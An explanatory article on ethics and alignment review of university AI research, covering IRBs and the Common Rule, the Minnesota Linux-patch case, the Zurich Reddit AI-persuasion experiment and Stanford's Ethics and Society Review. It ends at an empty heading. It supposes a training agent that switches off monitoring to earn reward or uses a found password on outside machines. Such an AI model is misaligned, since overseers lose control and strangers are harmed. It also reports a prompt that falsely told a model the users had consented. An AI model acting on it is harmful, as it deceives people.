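# Ethics and alignment review in university AI laboratories and their partnerships with industry

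## What is ethics or alignment review of university AI research?

In an ethics review of AI research, people outside the research team examine a project for possible harm to the people it studies, to particular groups or to society. They may have the power to advise, require changes or refuse approval. In an alignment review, reviewers examine whether an AI system that the project builds or studies may pursue goals its makers did not intend, gain dangerous capabilities or act outside its permitted scope, and what safeguards the team has against this. Universities have decades of practice in protecting research participants, but most AI projects have no participants, and usually nobody outside the team has to examine them before they start.

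A hypothetical project illustrates the distinctions. A university group trains a software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out computer tasks by running commands and editing files. The group uses scripts to generate every training task, in which the agent repairs invented faults in a fictitious company network. A federal grant pays for part of the work and an AI company pays for the rest. When the project ends, the group plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it.

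### The research ethics committee

Researchers who want to study people usually need prior approval from a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Most jurisdictions legally require such review for biomedical studies, according to *EthicAlly* (2025), a paper on a prototype AI assistant that helps researchers prepare ethics applications.

US federal rules, published in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, require a review committee to have at least five members, including at least one scientist, one person whose main concerns are non-scientific, and one with no other tie to the institution. The committee may consult outside experts, but they do not vote. It can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse it, and it can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or does unexpected serious harm to participants. University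 officials may stop an approved project, but they may not let one go ahead without the committee's approval. Before approving a study, the committee must find, among other things, that the researchers have kept risks to participants as low as sound design allows, that those risks are reasonable against the expected benefits, that the selection of participants is fair, and that participants will give informed consent.

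Committees of this kind take their principles from the Belmont Report, but they are older than it. The US Congress created a national commission in July 1974 to work out the ethics of research on people, and the commission's report is dated 18 April 1979. The text, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online, already lists members of institutional review boards among its intended readers. It begins with the experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Nuremberg code that followed, then sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means doing no harm, and getting the most benefit for the least risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

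These principles served as a foundation for the Common Rule, the regulation that HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies share. It dates from 1991, and the agencies revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

The Belmont commissioners held that beneficence applies to "the entire enterprise of research" as well as to single projects, and that the longer-term risks of new knowledge deserve recognition. But they assigned that wider duty to "members of the larger society" and not to any particular body. Under the Common Rule, the committee has the narrower job of weighing one project's risks to the people in it.

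### Why most AI research falls outside

Two provisions of the Common Rule account for most of the exclusions. One is the definition of a human subject: a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. An excerpt in National Academies Press' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* shows that the core of this wording was already in the rules of 1981 and 1991, when hardly anyone could have had machine learning in mind.

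HHS publishes decision charts for committees and researchers, and the first question is whether an activity is human-subjects research at all. For the agent project, the answer is no, because the group interacts with nobody and the employees in its fictitious companies are not living individuals. The committee therefore has nothing to review. Actual projects of this type have the same outcome. *SREGym* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents that keep online services running. The checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, includes a question about committee approval. The researchers answered that it did not apply because their work involved no human subjects, which is correct under the rules.

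Using real people's data would not necessarily change the outcome. The Common Rule exempts the reuse of publicly available identifiable information, which includes much of what AI researchers collect from the web. It also does not cover information from which the researcher cannot readily identify anyone. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators doubt the distinction between identifiable and non-identifiable information still holds, because AI makes it easier to re-identify people in anonymized data.

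The other provision limits what a committee may weigh when it does review a study. Suppose the group recruits thirty system administrators to work alongside the agent and records their screens. The administrators are human subjects, so a standard committee could ask whether they know what the software records, whether they can leave halfway without losing their pay, and whether an employer could get hold of a recording in which someone makes an expensive mistake. It would not ask who will use the agent after the release or for what. Under the eCFR text, committees "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, when they count its risks. A broader definition of a human subject would therefore bring more projects before committees but would not, by itself, bring harm to society into the review.

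The head of a federal department can, however, extend some or all of the regulation's requirements to research it does not otherwise cover. Institutions must also have a procedure for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", and "others" would presumably include a stranger whose computer the agent damaged during the study. But reporting is required only in studies the regulation already covers, and only after something has gone wrong.

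McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, estimates that roughly 9% of papers at two large conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, collected new data from people between 2021 and 2023. A language model classified the papers, and the count excludes projects that reuse existing personal data, so 9% is not the share that falls under the Common Rule. It is still good evidence that most published AI work does not meet the usual trigger for ethics review.

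The gap also extends beyond American law. In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) searched the public websites of the Russell Group, 24 research-intensive British universities, and found research ethics policies for 22 of them. Most of the policies frame risk in terms of participants and their data. Thirteen mention the environment but generally don't specify how much harm triggers a review, so a computing project that does serious environmental harm but uses no human data can go ahead unexamined. The survey is small and described in the paper as non-comprehensive. It concerns environmental harm, not AI safety, but in both areas a committee cannot judge a project that its policy does not send to it.

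### Participants, society and the system itself

Reviewers of an AI project can look for harm to participants, harm to society, or unsafe behaviour by the system, and a single project may raise all three. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a Stanford University proposal for AI tutoring systems to be tested online and in schools. The pupils in those trials are participants, and review committees routinely consider participants' consent and privacy. Reviewers also asked whether schools would use the tutors as a reason to employ fewer teachers, a harm to society that would fall on people outside the study. And they asked what the system would learn. If it were rewarded for keeping pupils engaged over the long term, it might learn to score well by concentrating on pupils who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those at risk of dropping out.

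The Stanford reviewers treated that last problem as one of fairness to poorer pupils, which it is. But it arises because what the designers rewarded differs from what they wanted, so such a tutor can do harm even when nobody misuses it. Alignment reviews exist to find this kind of fault.

The agent project has no participants to harm unless the group recruits its administrators, but harm to society is a serious possibility. An agent that can find and repair faults in a network may also be able to find and exploit them, and once the weights are public, the group can't control which of these a stranger uses it for. Reviewers call this dual use, meaning that someone could use work done for a good purpose to cause harm. They might also ask how a cheap repair agent that can work around the clock would affect the jobs of the people who now do repairs.

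Separately, the agent itself could behave unsafely long before its release. If the training software gives a reward whenever the monitoring system reports no faults, the agent may learn to switch off the monitoring. If it finds a password, it may use it on a machine outside its task, and that machine may belong to somebody else if the laboratory has left the training computers connected to the internet. The Common Rule's instruction on long-range effects does not apply to damage during training, which is an immediate effect of the research. The committee still would not weigh this damage, because its criteria concern risks to subjects and the owner of the damaged machine is not a subject.

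These objects of review are worth separating because they call for different remedies and different reviewers. A consent form, for example, does not address dual use. If an agent is already misbehaving on the university's network, withholding its weights won't help, and the group needs containment, meaning technical limits on which networks, accounts and outside computers the system can reach. A philosopher or a lawyer can judge whether administrators have understood what they are agreeing to, but the panel also needs someone who can read a reward function and notice that it rewards the agent for silencing an alarm. The objects of review do overlap when an agent is released, because any unsafe habits it picked up in the laboratory become a problem for everyone who runs it.

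### Who reviews, when, and with what power

Several kinds of people besides the committee can examine a project. They come in at different moments and their powers vary a great deal.

| Reviewer | Usual moment | Power | In the agent project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Before any work with people; follow-up during the study | Approval, required changes, refusal | None, until the group recruits people |
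| Funder | At the proposal, before money flows | Conditions on the grant, or no grant | Could make the money depend on a plan for containment and for the release |
| Embedded ethicist, an ethicist or social scientist who works inside the team | During the work | Advice | Could question the reward while the group can still change it |
| Company | Before it commits money or access; before release or publication | Depends on the agreement and on its internal rules | Could ask for safety tests before the release, or for a delay that suits its business |
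| Conference | At submission, when the research is over | Comments, required revisions, rejection of the paper | Could reject the paper, but could not recall the weights |

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares these arrangements and shows a gap in them. Research ethics committees act early, but they review only human-subjects research and only its direct effects. Funders also act early, and they consider wider consequences in all fields, but their forms tend to invite applicants to describe benefits. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement on each paper's consequences for society. This requirement covered nearly all papers, and harms as well as benefits, but it applied only after the research was finished. That year the conference referred 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four of them, and accepted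 seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The conference could therefore block or change papers, but a rejected author still has the results, the code and the model.

Nobody in that comparison reviews all research at an early stage for harm to society. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is an attempt to do so. It withholds grant money until a panel has worked through a project's risks with the researchers. Some companies have their own reviewers. Bernstein and colleagues cite the ethics review programme that Microsoft Research set up in 2013, which considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. They describe such a broad view as rare.

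In AI research, review just before release deserves particular attention because a group can correct or withdraw a paper but cannot get a model's weights back once other people have copied them. A review at publication may be too late if the group put the weights online with the first draft.

### Ties with companies

Companies play a large part in AI research because it is expensive. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that companies' research budgets and computing power give them disproportionate influence over the field, and that they bring commercial interests into the research process.

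University laboratories have several kinds of ties with companies, and one laboratory may have most of them at once. Under a sponsored research agreement, a company pays for a project, and the contract sets the terms for publication, ownership, data and termination. A company may also give money to a laboratory or professor as a gift, which normally carries no contractual claim to results, though the recipient may well hope for another gift. In a joint laboratory, university and company staff work on a shared programme, often for years. A person with a dual appointment holds posts at both institutions and may supervise students at the university while drawing a salary from the company. Computing credits give researchers free or discounted time on a company's machines. Model access lets them use the company's AI models, sometimes in versions unavailable to the public, for as long as the company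 agrees.

In the agent project, the company provides money under a contract as well as computing credits, and it employs the lead professor one day a week. These ties create a conflict of interest, meaning they could bias a researcher's judgement, for instance about whether the agent is safe enough to release by the sponsor's preferred date. A standard ethics committee is poorly placed to notice this conflict because the Common Rule's approval criteria don't cover the sponsor's interest in the result. The rule does bar committee members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest themselves. Whether the rule applies can also depend on who funds the research, since it covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. If the company paid for everything, the group could recruit its thirty administrators without any duty under the Common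 Rule to seek approval, though the university's own policy or another law might still require it.

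## How well do existing research ethics committees handle AI projects?

A research ethics committee may fail to stop or improve a harmful AI project because of limits in its scope, expertise or authority. The project may never reach the committee, or the committee may decide that its rules do not cover it. If the committee does review the project, it may have no member who understands the risk, or it may identify the risk but have no power to make the researchers act on its advice. A reform that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others.

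Nobody has measured how often each fault occurs. The evidence consists mainly of a British consultation, a count of what published papers disclose, and a few cases that became scandals. The scandals are a biased sample, because cases in which a committee persuades researchers to drop a bad idea are rarely reported.

### What committee members and researchers report

The broadest account is *Looking before we leap* (2022) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The institute worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The team reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private AI research institutions, and interviewed eight specialists. It also wrote six mock research proposals for committees to practise on.

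The team describes six problems:

- Committee members are often unpaid, and many lack the time and training to judge AI work.
- Their principles come from medicine and assume a researcher who deals directly with a subject, whereas an AI researcher may never meet the people in a dataset.
- Newer principles for AI mostly address the development and deployment of systems, and committees have not consistently adopted them.
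- Projects that involve several universities, or a university and a company, may go through several reviews with different standards.
- Committees usually review a project once, before it starts, when many of its harms are hard to predict.
- Company committees often keep their procedures and decisions secret, which has made some outside partners suspicious of them.

These findings are good evidence of what insiders find difficult, but they don't show how often committees make bad decisions. The institute points to controversial projects that passed institutional review, including image-recognition studies that claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality. It gives no count of comparable projects that committees refused or changed.

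The institute makes eight recommendations. Committees should ask researchers for statements on wider effects on society, review high-risk projects at more than one stage, and recruit members from several disciplines as well as people whom the research may affect. Universities should set up centres for training and for sharing cases, and company laboratories should open their decisions to outsiders. Funders, conferences and national bodies should reward researchers for thinking about consequences, pay for reviewers' time, and agree on common principles, which the institute calls "Belmont 2.0". Most of the recommendations concern scope and expertise, and none would give committees more power over researchers. The institute assumes that committees can already reject a proposal, but a 2025 case at the University of Zurich showed that some cannot.

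Evidence of what has happened to these recommendations is patchy. Gold and Purves's survey of British universities' policies offers a partial check, because it covers the environment, one of the wider effects the institute wanted committees to consider. They judge that many of the policies' references to the environment date from the last two or three years. But the wording seems to come from national agreements on research integrity and sustainability, so it isn't evidence that universities acted on the institute's advice. At three universities, only the misconduct policy mentions the environment, which can support a complaint afterwards but doesn't send a project to a committee beforehand.

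### Paid data workers

Some AI projects involve people directly, as when researchers pay workers on online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label images, rate a model's answers or write training examples. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) examined whether researchers who use such workers report an ethics review in their papers (*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*).

They searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS from 2018 to 2021 and of ICLR, another leading AI conference, from 2018 to 2022. After reading the candidates, they kept 143 NeurIPS papers and 128 ICLR papers with new data collected from online workers. They added 275 papers mentioning Mechanical Turk from Springer's AI journals. For comparison, they used 268 psychology papers from Springer journals and 66 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

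| Venue | Papers | Mention ethics review | Mention payment | Mention consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The large gap in how often papers mention an ethics review may partly reflect the kind of work involved. About 95% of the psychology papers studied the workers' own behaviour, while about 70% of the papers at the two AI conferences used workers to evaluate something, often a model's output. A worker who confirms that a photograph shows a dog gives information about the photograph and not about herself, so it is unclear whether she is a human subject under the American definition. When Hawkins and Mittelstadt compared only the papers that studied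 behaviour, 10 of 22 at NeurIPS (45%) mentioned an ethics review, close to CHI's 47% but well below psychology's 73%. None of the nine at ICLR did. The samples are small, but the type of task seems to explain much of the difference between NeurIPS and CHI and less of the difference between NeurIPS and psychology.

Company involvement is another possible explanation. Among the AI papers, 14% of those written entirely at universities mentioned ethics review, compared with 2% of those written entirely in industry and 3% of those with authors from more than one type of institution. Hawkins and Mittelstadt do not think company involvement is a sufficient explanation, because the university papers also mentioned review far less often than psychology papers did. Still, the rate for mixed papers was much closer to the industry rate than to the university rate, which is a reason to ask who takes responsibility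 for review in a partnership. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison does not adjust for the type of task or the venue.

Publication rules had an uneven effect. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors about workers' pay and committee approval. The share of papers that disclosed payment rose from 12% to 54% in a year, while the share that mentioned ethics review went from 18% to 19%. This is probably because authors can look up what they paid when they fill in the checklist, but cannot seek approval for work they have already finished. The checklist also asked about approval only "if applicable", and a team that believes its workers are not human subjects will answer that the question does not apply.

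Hawkins, who worked at DeepMind during the study, and Mittelstadt also suggest that computer science departments teach little research ethics and have less experience of studying people. Their data cannot show which explanation matters most, because they counted disclosures of ethics review rather than the reviews themselves. A paper that doesn't mention review may come from a team that had approval and didn't report it, or from one that never asked for it. The same limit applies to a 2021 study of papers that used data from the discussion site Reddit. Only 13.9% of those papers mentioned an ethics board or a similar term, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

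The figures point to a problem of scope. Researchers are usually the first to decide whether their work needs review, and the definition they use fits AI work badly.

### The flawed Linux patches

In a University of Minnesota case about software security, not AI, a committee made that decision itself. Two researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They wanted to learn whether the maintainers would notice the flaws, and they did not ask for consent.

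After criticism in late 2020, Wu and Lu published a clarification saying they had not initially applied for review because they did not regard the project as research on people. When they later consulted the university's committee, it agreed and issued a letter of exemption. In April 2021 a senior kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, announced a ban on contributions from the university. The researchers then apologised and withdrew their paper, which a major security conference had already accepted.

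The committee's classification is defensible on the wording of the rules. Wu and Lu said they were studying how the project handles patches, and American rules cover research that obtains information about living individuals. But people handle patches by reading code and making decisions, and the researchers took up those people's time to see whether they would make a mistake. A committee that knew how open-source projects work might have seen the study that way. The case is therefore mainly a failure of scope, to which some lack of expertise contributed. Authority was not the problem, because an American committee can refuse a study it takes up, but this committee considered the project only after the research had been done.

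### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences recognised the main problems with an AI project before it began. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher at the university submitted four planned studies to the committee in April 2024, one of which would use AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

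The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a mark called a delta to replies that convince them. The forum's rules banned AI bots, so if the team had followed the committee's advice, it could not have run the study without an exception from the moderators.

The team went ahead without asking them. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the design and covers November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, another model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the reply used those guesses. In the third, the team used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post,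 the system generated 16 candidate replies, another model chose one, and a semi-automated account published it after a random delay. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments.

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the forum's moderators describe accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In written instructions that later became public, the team also falsely told one of its models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, presumably to keep it from refusing the task. A committee would discover such a statement only if it asked to see the prompts, and a committee used to questionnaires and consent forms may not think to ask.

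The plan also seems to have changed after the review. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, but the team switched to personal profiles without seeking approval.

The team reported that 18% of the personalised replies and 17% of the generic ones won a delta, against 3% of comments by ordinary users. These figures should be treated with caution because the team counted only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on, dropping those that later disappeared, and did not randomly assign any posts to human writers. The difference between the personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the study, produced no clear gain.

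The moderators told their users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers, who remained anonymous, replied that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance to society justified breaking the forum's rules. The first point has some merit, since people behave differently when they know that a message may be fake. But misinformation researchers have a compromise, also described by Swissinfo, in which they tell people that they are in a study and disguise only its exact purpose. As another alternative, the moderators mentioned that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its active users.

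The moderators complained to the university. By their account, the faculty's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university declined to block publication, which it said was beyond its remit, and argued that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must tell participants about even low risks, because participants provide a service. Reddit announced formal legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

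### Why the committee's advice did not bind

A university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the ethics committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out the project and publishing the results.

The University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020) sets out the rules for the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The committee examines a project when its leader applies, then issues an opinion, which can be positive, negative, or positive on condition that the researchers make certain changes. The rules specify no consequence if the researchers ignore a condition. If a planned change raises a new ethical concern, the leader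 "should" submit it for review. A positive opinion can remain valid for up to four years. Swiss law requires approval from a cantonal committee for research on diseases or on the workings of the human body, but studies of online behaviour usually fall outside that law.

The researcher's employment made responsibility even harder to assign. According to the university, the lead researcher left in September 2024 and only then began the experiment, so no Zurich staff or students were working on it. Yet the team claimed in its abstract that it had approval from the university's ethics committee, and the principal investigator received a warning through the university. The Zurich data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. Similar confusion could arise in a company partnership if a researcher takes an approved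 project from one employer to the other.

Limited expertise played some part in this case, particularly if nobody asked about prompts or profiles. But the committee had identified the lack of consent and the platform's rules as problems a year before the scandal. It did not have the authority to make the researchers address them. The Minnesota committee had that authority but considered the project outside its scope.

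### Whether Zurich reformed its review

After the scandal, the university promised a stricter procedure. In particular, the committee intended to coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them. The committee's later documents show little sign of this.

The committee's guidance for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, dates from 24 September 2025, five months after the promise. It requires researchers to explain any deception to participants immediately after collecting the data. If they collected data covertly, they must then obtain each person's written consent to use it. On a plain reading, these rules would have prevented the Reddit team from using most of its data. The committee also refuses to register a study after data collection has begun, so a Zurich team could not apply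 at the end, as the Minnesota researchers did.

The guidance does not mention AI or consultation with online communities. Applicants must attach every questionnaire, but no similar rule covers the prompts they give to a model. Researchers also still decide whether to apply. In the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a self-assessment form for the spring semester, the person responsible for a study answers a list of questions and then decides whether an application is necessary.

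The committee's written procedure does not contain the specific reform that the university announced, although the committee may have become stricter in its meetings or may contact moderators informally. The University of Basel has taken a firmer line on who must apply. According to its undated notice, *University Ethics Committee*, new regulations make review compulsory for certain kinds of project, including those involving minors. This gives researchers less discretion over whether to apply, but it does not by itself require them to follow the committee's decision.

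### Would a wider scope help?

Gold and Purves have proposed a way to bring computing projects before a committee even when they involve no people. Their concern is environmental harm, but the proposal is a useful test of what a wider scope can achieve. A researcher would answer four questions with yes or no:

1. Does the project need specialist hardware, such as graphics processors?
2. Does it use cloud computing for scale or convenience?
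3. Does it use algorithms that need more computation or storage than typical desktop software?
4. Does it use services that depend on any of these, such as large language models?

A single yes would send the project to review. Gold and Purves avoided a numerical threshold because projects just above and just below it would be practically the same. Their example is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

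These questions are easier to answer than whether a data worker is a human subject, and they would bring many projects under review. The group in the hypothetical agent project would answer yes to the first if it trained its agent on graphics processors. The Zurich team would have answered yes to the fourth. The Minnesota researchers might have answered no to all of them, since emailing a patch requires only an ordinary computer. A linguist who uses a chatbot to sort interview notes would have to apply, and reviewers would have to find time for her application. Gold and Purves recognise this danger and warn that researchers may ignore criteria they consider unrealistic.

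The proposal lists seven criteria for reviewers. Applicants would have to justify the amount of data, the need for the technology, the length of storage, the amount of computation and the use of outside services. They would also estimate the direct environmental impact and explain how they will reuse existing equipment. In a separate exercise, researchers mark whether each part of the project will increase, reduce or leave unchanged various environmental pressures now, in five years and in ten years. They then consider whether the project would still be possible if none of the increases were allowed.

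This gives reviewers some of the expertise they lack, but only on environmental impact. The agent project could meet all seven criteria with a modest carbon estimate and still release a tool that helps strangers break into networks. A screening question for dangerous capabilities would need its own criteria and people able to apply them.

The proposal does not give committees new powers either, and in England the law may limit how they use the ones they have. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 gave universities new duties, and the regulator's guidance advises them to limit ethics review to ethical issues, excluding the quality of research and the institution's reputation. Gold and Purves reply that quality and ethics are hard to separate, since a badly designed study wastes energy. But a reviewer who asks whether a smaller model would do is also judging the method, and an applicant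 could object that this is outside the committee's remit. Gold has practical experience of such boundaries as co-chair of a research ethics committee at University College London. He and Purves hope to pilot the framework with universities, which would give a first indication of how many projects would go to a committee under the four questions and whether researchers answer them honestly.

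## What happens when grant money depends on an ethics and society review?

The Minnesota committee decided that a harmful project was outside its scope, and the Zurich committee could not enforce its advice. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is an attempt to solve both problems. It applies to AI projects whether or not they study people, and the grant programme withholds the money until the researchers have completed the review.

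The idea for the review began with a rejected grant application. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with four of the designers, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email about the application in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that review boards looked at risks to human subjects but not to human society. Bernstein and the political scientist Margaret Levi took the problem to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. HAI's leaders put them in touch with David Magnus, a bioethicist with long experience of ethics review. Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020*, an application form, lists all four as chairs of the panel, which it calls by its original name, the Ethics Review Board.

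### Why the designers chose funding

Most AI researchers at Stanford can start a project without asking a committee, but they still need money. Bernstein and colleagues therefore saw the grant application as one of the few points where a university has leverage over researchers. Voluntary checklists and advice sessions mostly attract people who already care about ethics, whereas a grant condition applies to every applicant. It also applies early, before a team has settled on its data, model and way of measuring success.

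The review has leverage only over projects that seek the funder's money. Bernstein and colleagues rely on this limit when they answer the objection that the ESR threatens academic freedom, since researchers can still pursue a project with other funding. But this also lets researchers avoid the review. The hypothetical agent project, with its federal grant and company sponsor, would never come before Stanford's panel, and a team that disliked the panel's demands could take its proposal to a company.

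### From the statement to the release of funds

Applicants submit an ESR statement with their grant proposal. In the first year, the statement had two parts. In the first part, researchers described the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that people in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and applied them to design decisions in their own project. One example in the instructions was a healthcare algorithm that might be biased against Black patients. The principle could be that developers must audit such algorithms for bias against under-represented groups, and the design decision would be to collect the data for an audit.

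The designers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The panel spends much of its effort obtaining good mitigation commitments, which are specific changes or safeguards that researchers promise in response to a risk. Under the later instructions, in Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, teams divide their answer for each risk into a description, a principle and a research design, and state explicitly what commitments they are making.

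Under the ESR's instructions, applicants leave out risks to research participants, which the ethics committee handles. The committee considers risks during the research, while the ESR considers risks after it. An agent that damages a stranger's computer during training would fit neither description, because the stranger isn't a participant and the damage happens during the research. This gap is one reason the ESR covers alignment poorly.

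HAI does its usual merit review first, then sends the ESR only the proposals it would like to fund. The panel is made up of faculty from across the university. In the first year they came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, history and medicine. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a complementary perspective. Each gives a score from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and comments on the risks, the proposed principles and how far the research design follows those principles.

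Researchers never see the scores. The chairs use them to choose the most worrying proposals for a meeting of the whole panel, where the assigned readers explain their concerns and the others make suggestions. By the end of the meeting, the chairs and panelists decide which proposals to recommend immediately and which teams must respond to the comments. Every team receives the written comments, even if its proposal has already passed. The comments are unsigned, which lets a panelist criticise a colleague's project without damaging the relationship.

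A team that must respond can consult the chairs, who pass its answer to the panelists and send back the panel's view. If the two sides aren't nearing agreement by email, they meet. The feedback takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, and researchers attach their replies and any new commitments to the original statement.

The ESR then makes its recommendation and HAI releases the money. The panel can recommend against funding, but its designers regard this as a last resort, and HAI keeps the final decision. Under the later instructions, disagreements that the panel and researchers cannot resolve go to HAI's executive leadership. The panel is therefore formally advisory, as in Zurich, but it advises the body that pays for the research. HAI might still overrule the panel to save a project that HAI has already approved on scientific merit.

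### Stress sensors in the workplace

In the review's first year, researchers in medicine and electrical engineering applied for a seed grant, the smaller kind of HAI award, to develop non-invasive sensing of stress at work. In their statement, they acknowledged that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. They offered no principle or design feature to prevent this, and promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously.

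The panelists asked which specific features would address the risk. One also referred the team to earlier work on giving participants information about their own stress levels. After meeting with one of the chairs, the researchers wrote a response about protecting the data they would collect. The response still did not cover what they should do early in the project about risks that would arise once a company sold the technology.

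When the panel pressed this point, the team promised to explain the privacy-preserving parts of its design, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The ESR decided that this promise and its conversations with the team were appropriate to the level of risk, and recommended the grant.

The commitment may have reduced the risk slightly. Engineers who turn research into products read the papers, and some will copy a privacy feature if the paper presents it as part of the method. But an employer who wants to know which employees are under stress has a reason to remove that feature, and Bernstein and colleagues mention nothing in the commitment that would prevent this, such as a licence condition or a limit on who may receive the software. The promise to protect the study's data is useful, but it protects only the study's participants, not the workers a later product might monitor.

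The ESR's later instructions include a stronger answer to a similar problem. In their example, researchers commit to running a sensing algorithm on the user's own device, keeping all the data there, and arguing for this approach in papers and talks. This default would favour the worker, because an employer would have to rebuild the software to collect anyone's readings. A determined company could still do that.

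### What other teams promised

The AI tutoring project received one of the large grants. Reviewers worried about teachers' jobs and about pupils at risk of dropping out. The team agreed to design every system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the pupil. This is a fairly strong commitment because it affects what the team builds and an outsider can check it. The team also put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of making the data representative and promised to test whether the tutor worked for diverse groups.

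The researchers' answer about the pupils at risk was weaker. They said that working out how to avoid neglecting these pupils was one of the aims of the research, and promised to consult experts in educational equity. The panel accepted this answer, which may have been honest at the start of a project but was only a plan to look for a safeguard.

Another team, in earth science and computer science, wanted to build models for remote sensing, or gathering information about the Earth's surface from a distance, for example by satellite. The researchers intended the models for sustainability work but recognised that authoritarian states could use them for surveillance. They argued that the project added little risk because such states already had the resources to collect the data needed to train similar models. They promised to work only on sustainability, and to test the models around the world,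 particularly in Africa, because similar models tend to focus on America.

The panelists replied that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would prefer other datasets. They suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area were already being watched, but they did not require a response, so the team was free to ignore the advice. A promise to keep one's own work peaceful also does little about dual use, because the concern is what other people will do with a published model.

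Stanford HAI (2024) describes a harder case in a letter advising the US National Science Foundation. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Chemists could use it to avoid dangerous compounds, but someone who wanted such compounds could use the same predictions to find them. The researchers noticed this when they read the examples of risks in the ESR's instructions. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor its use.

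The panelists encouraged the researchers to go further because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help, which led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

This is the best example of the coaching the designers hope to provide. The prompt helped the team find a serious risk, the panel judged the first remedy insufficient, and the team kept working on the problem after it was no longer obliged to. But the account comes from the ESR's own staff and chairs, and it ends with the framework, so it does not show what safeguards the finished tool had or whether they worked.

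### The first-year evaluation

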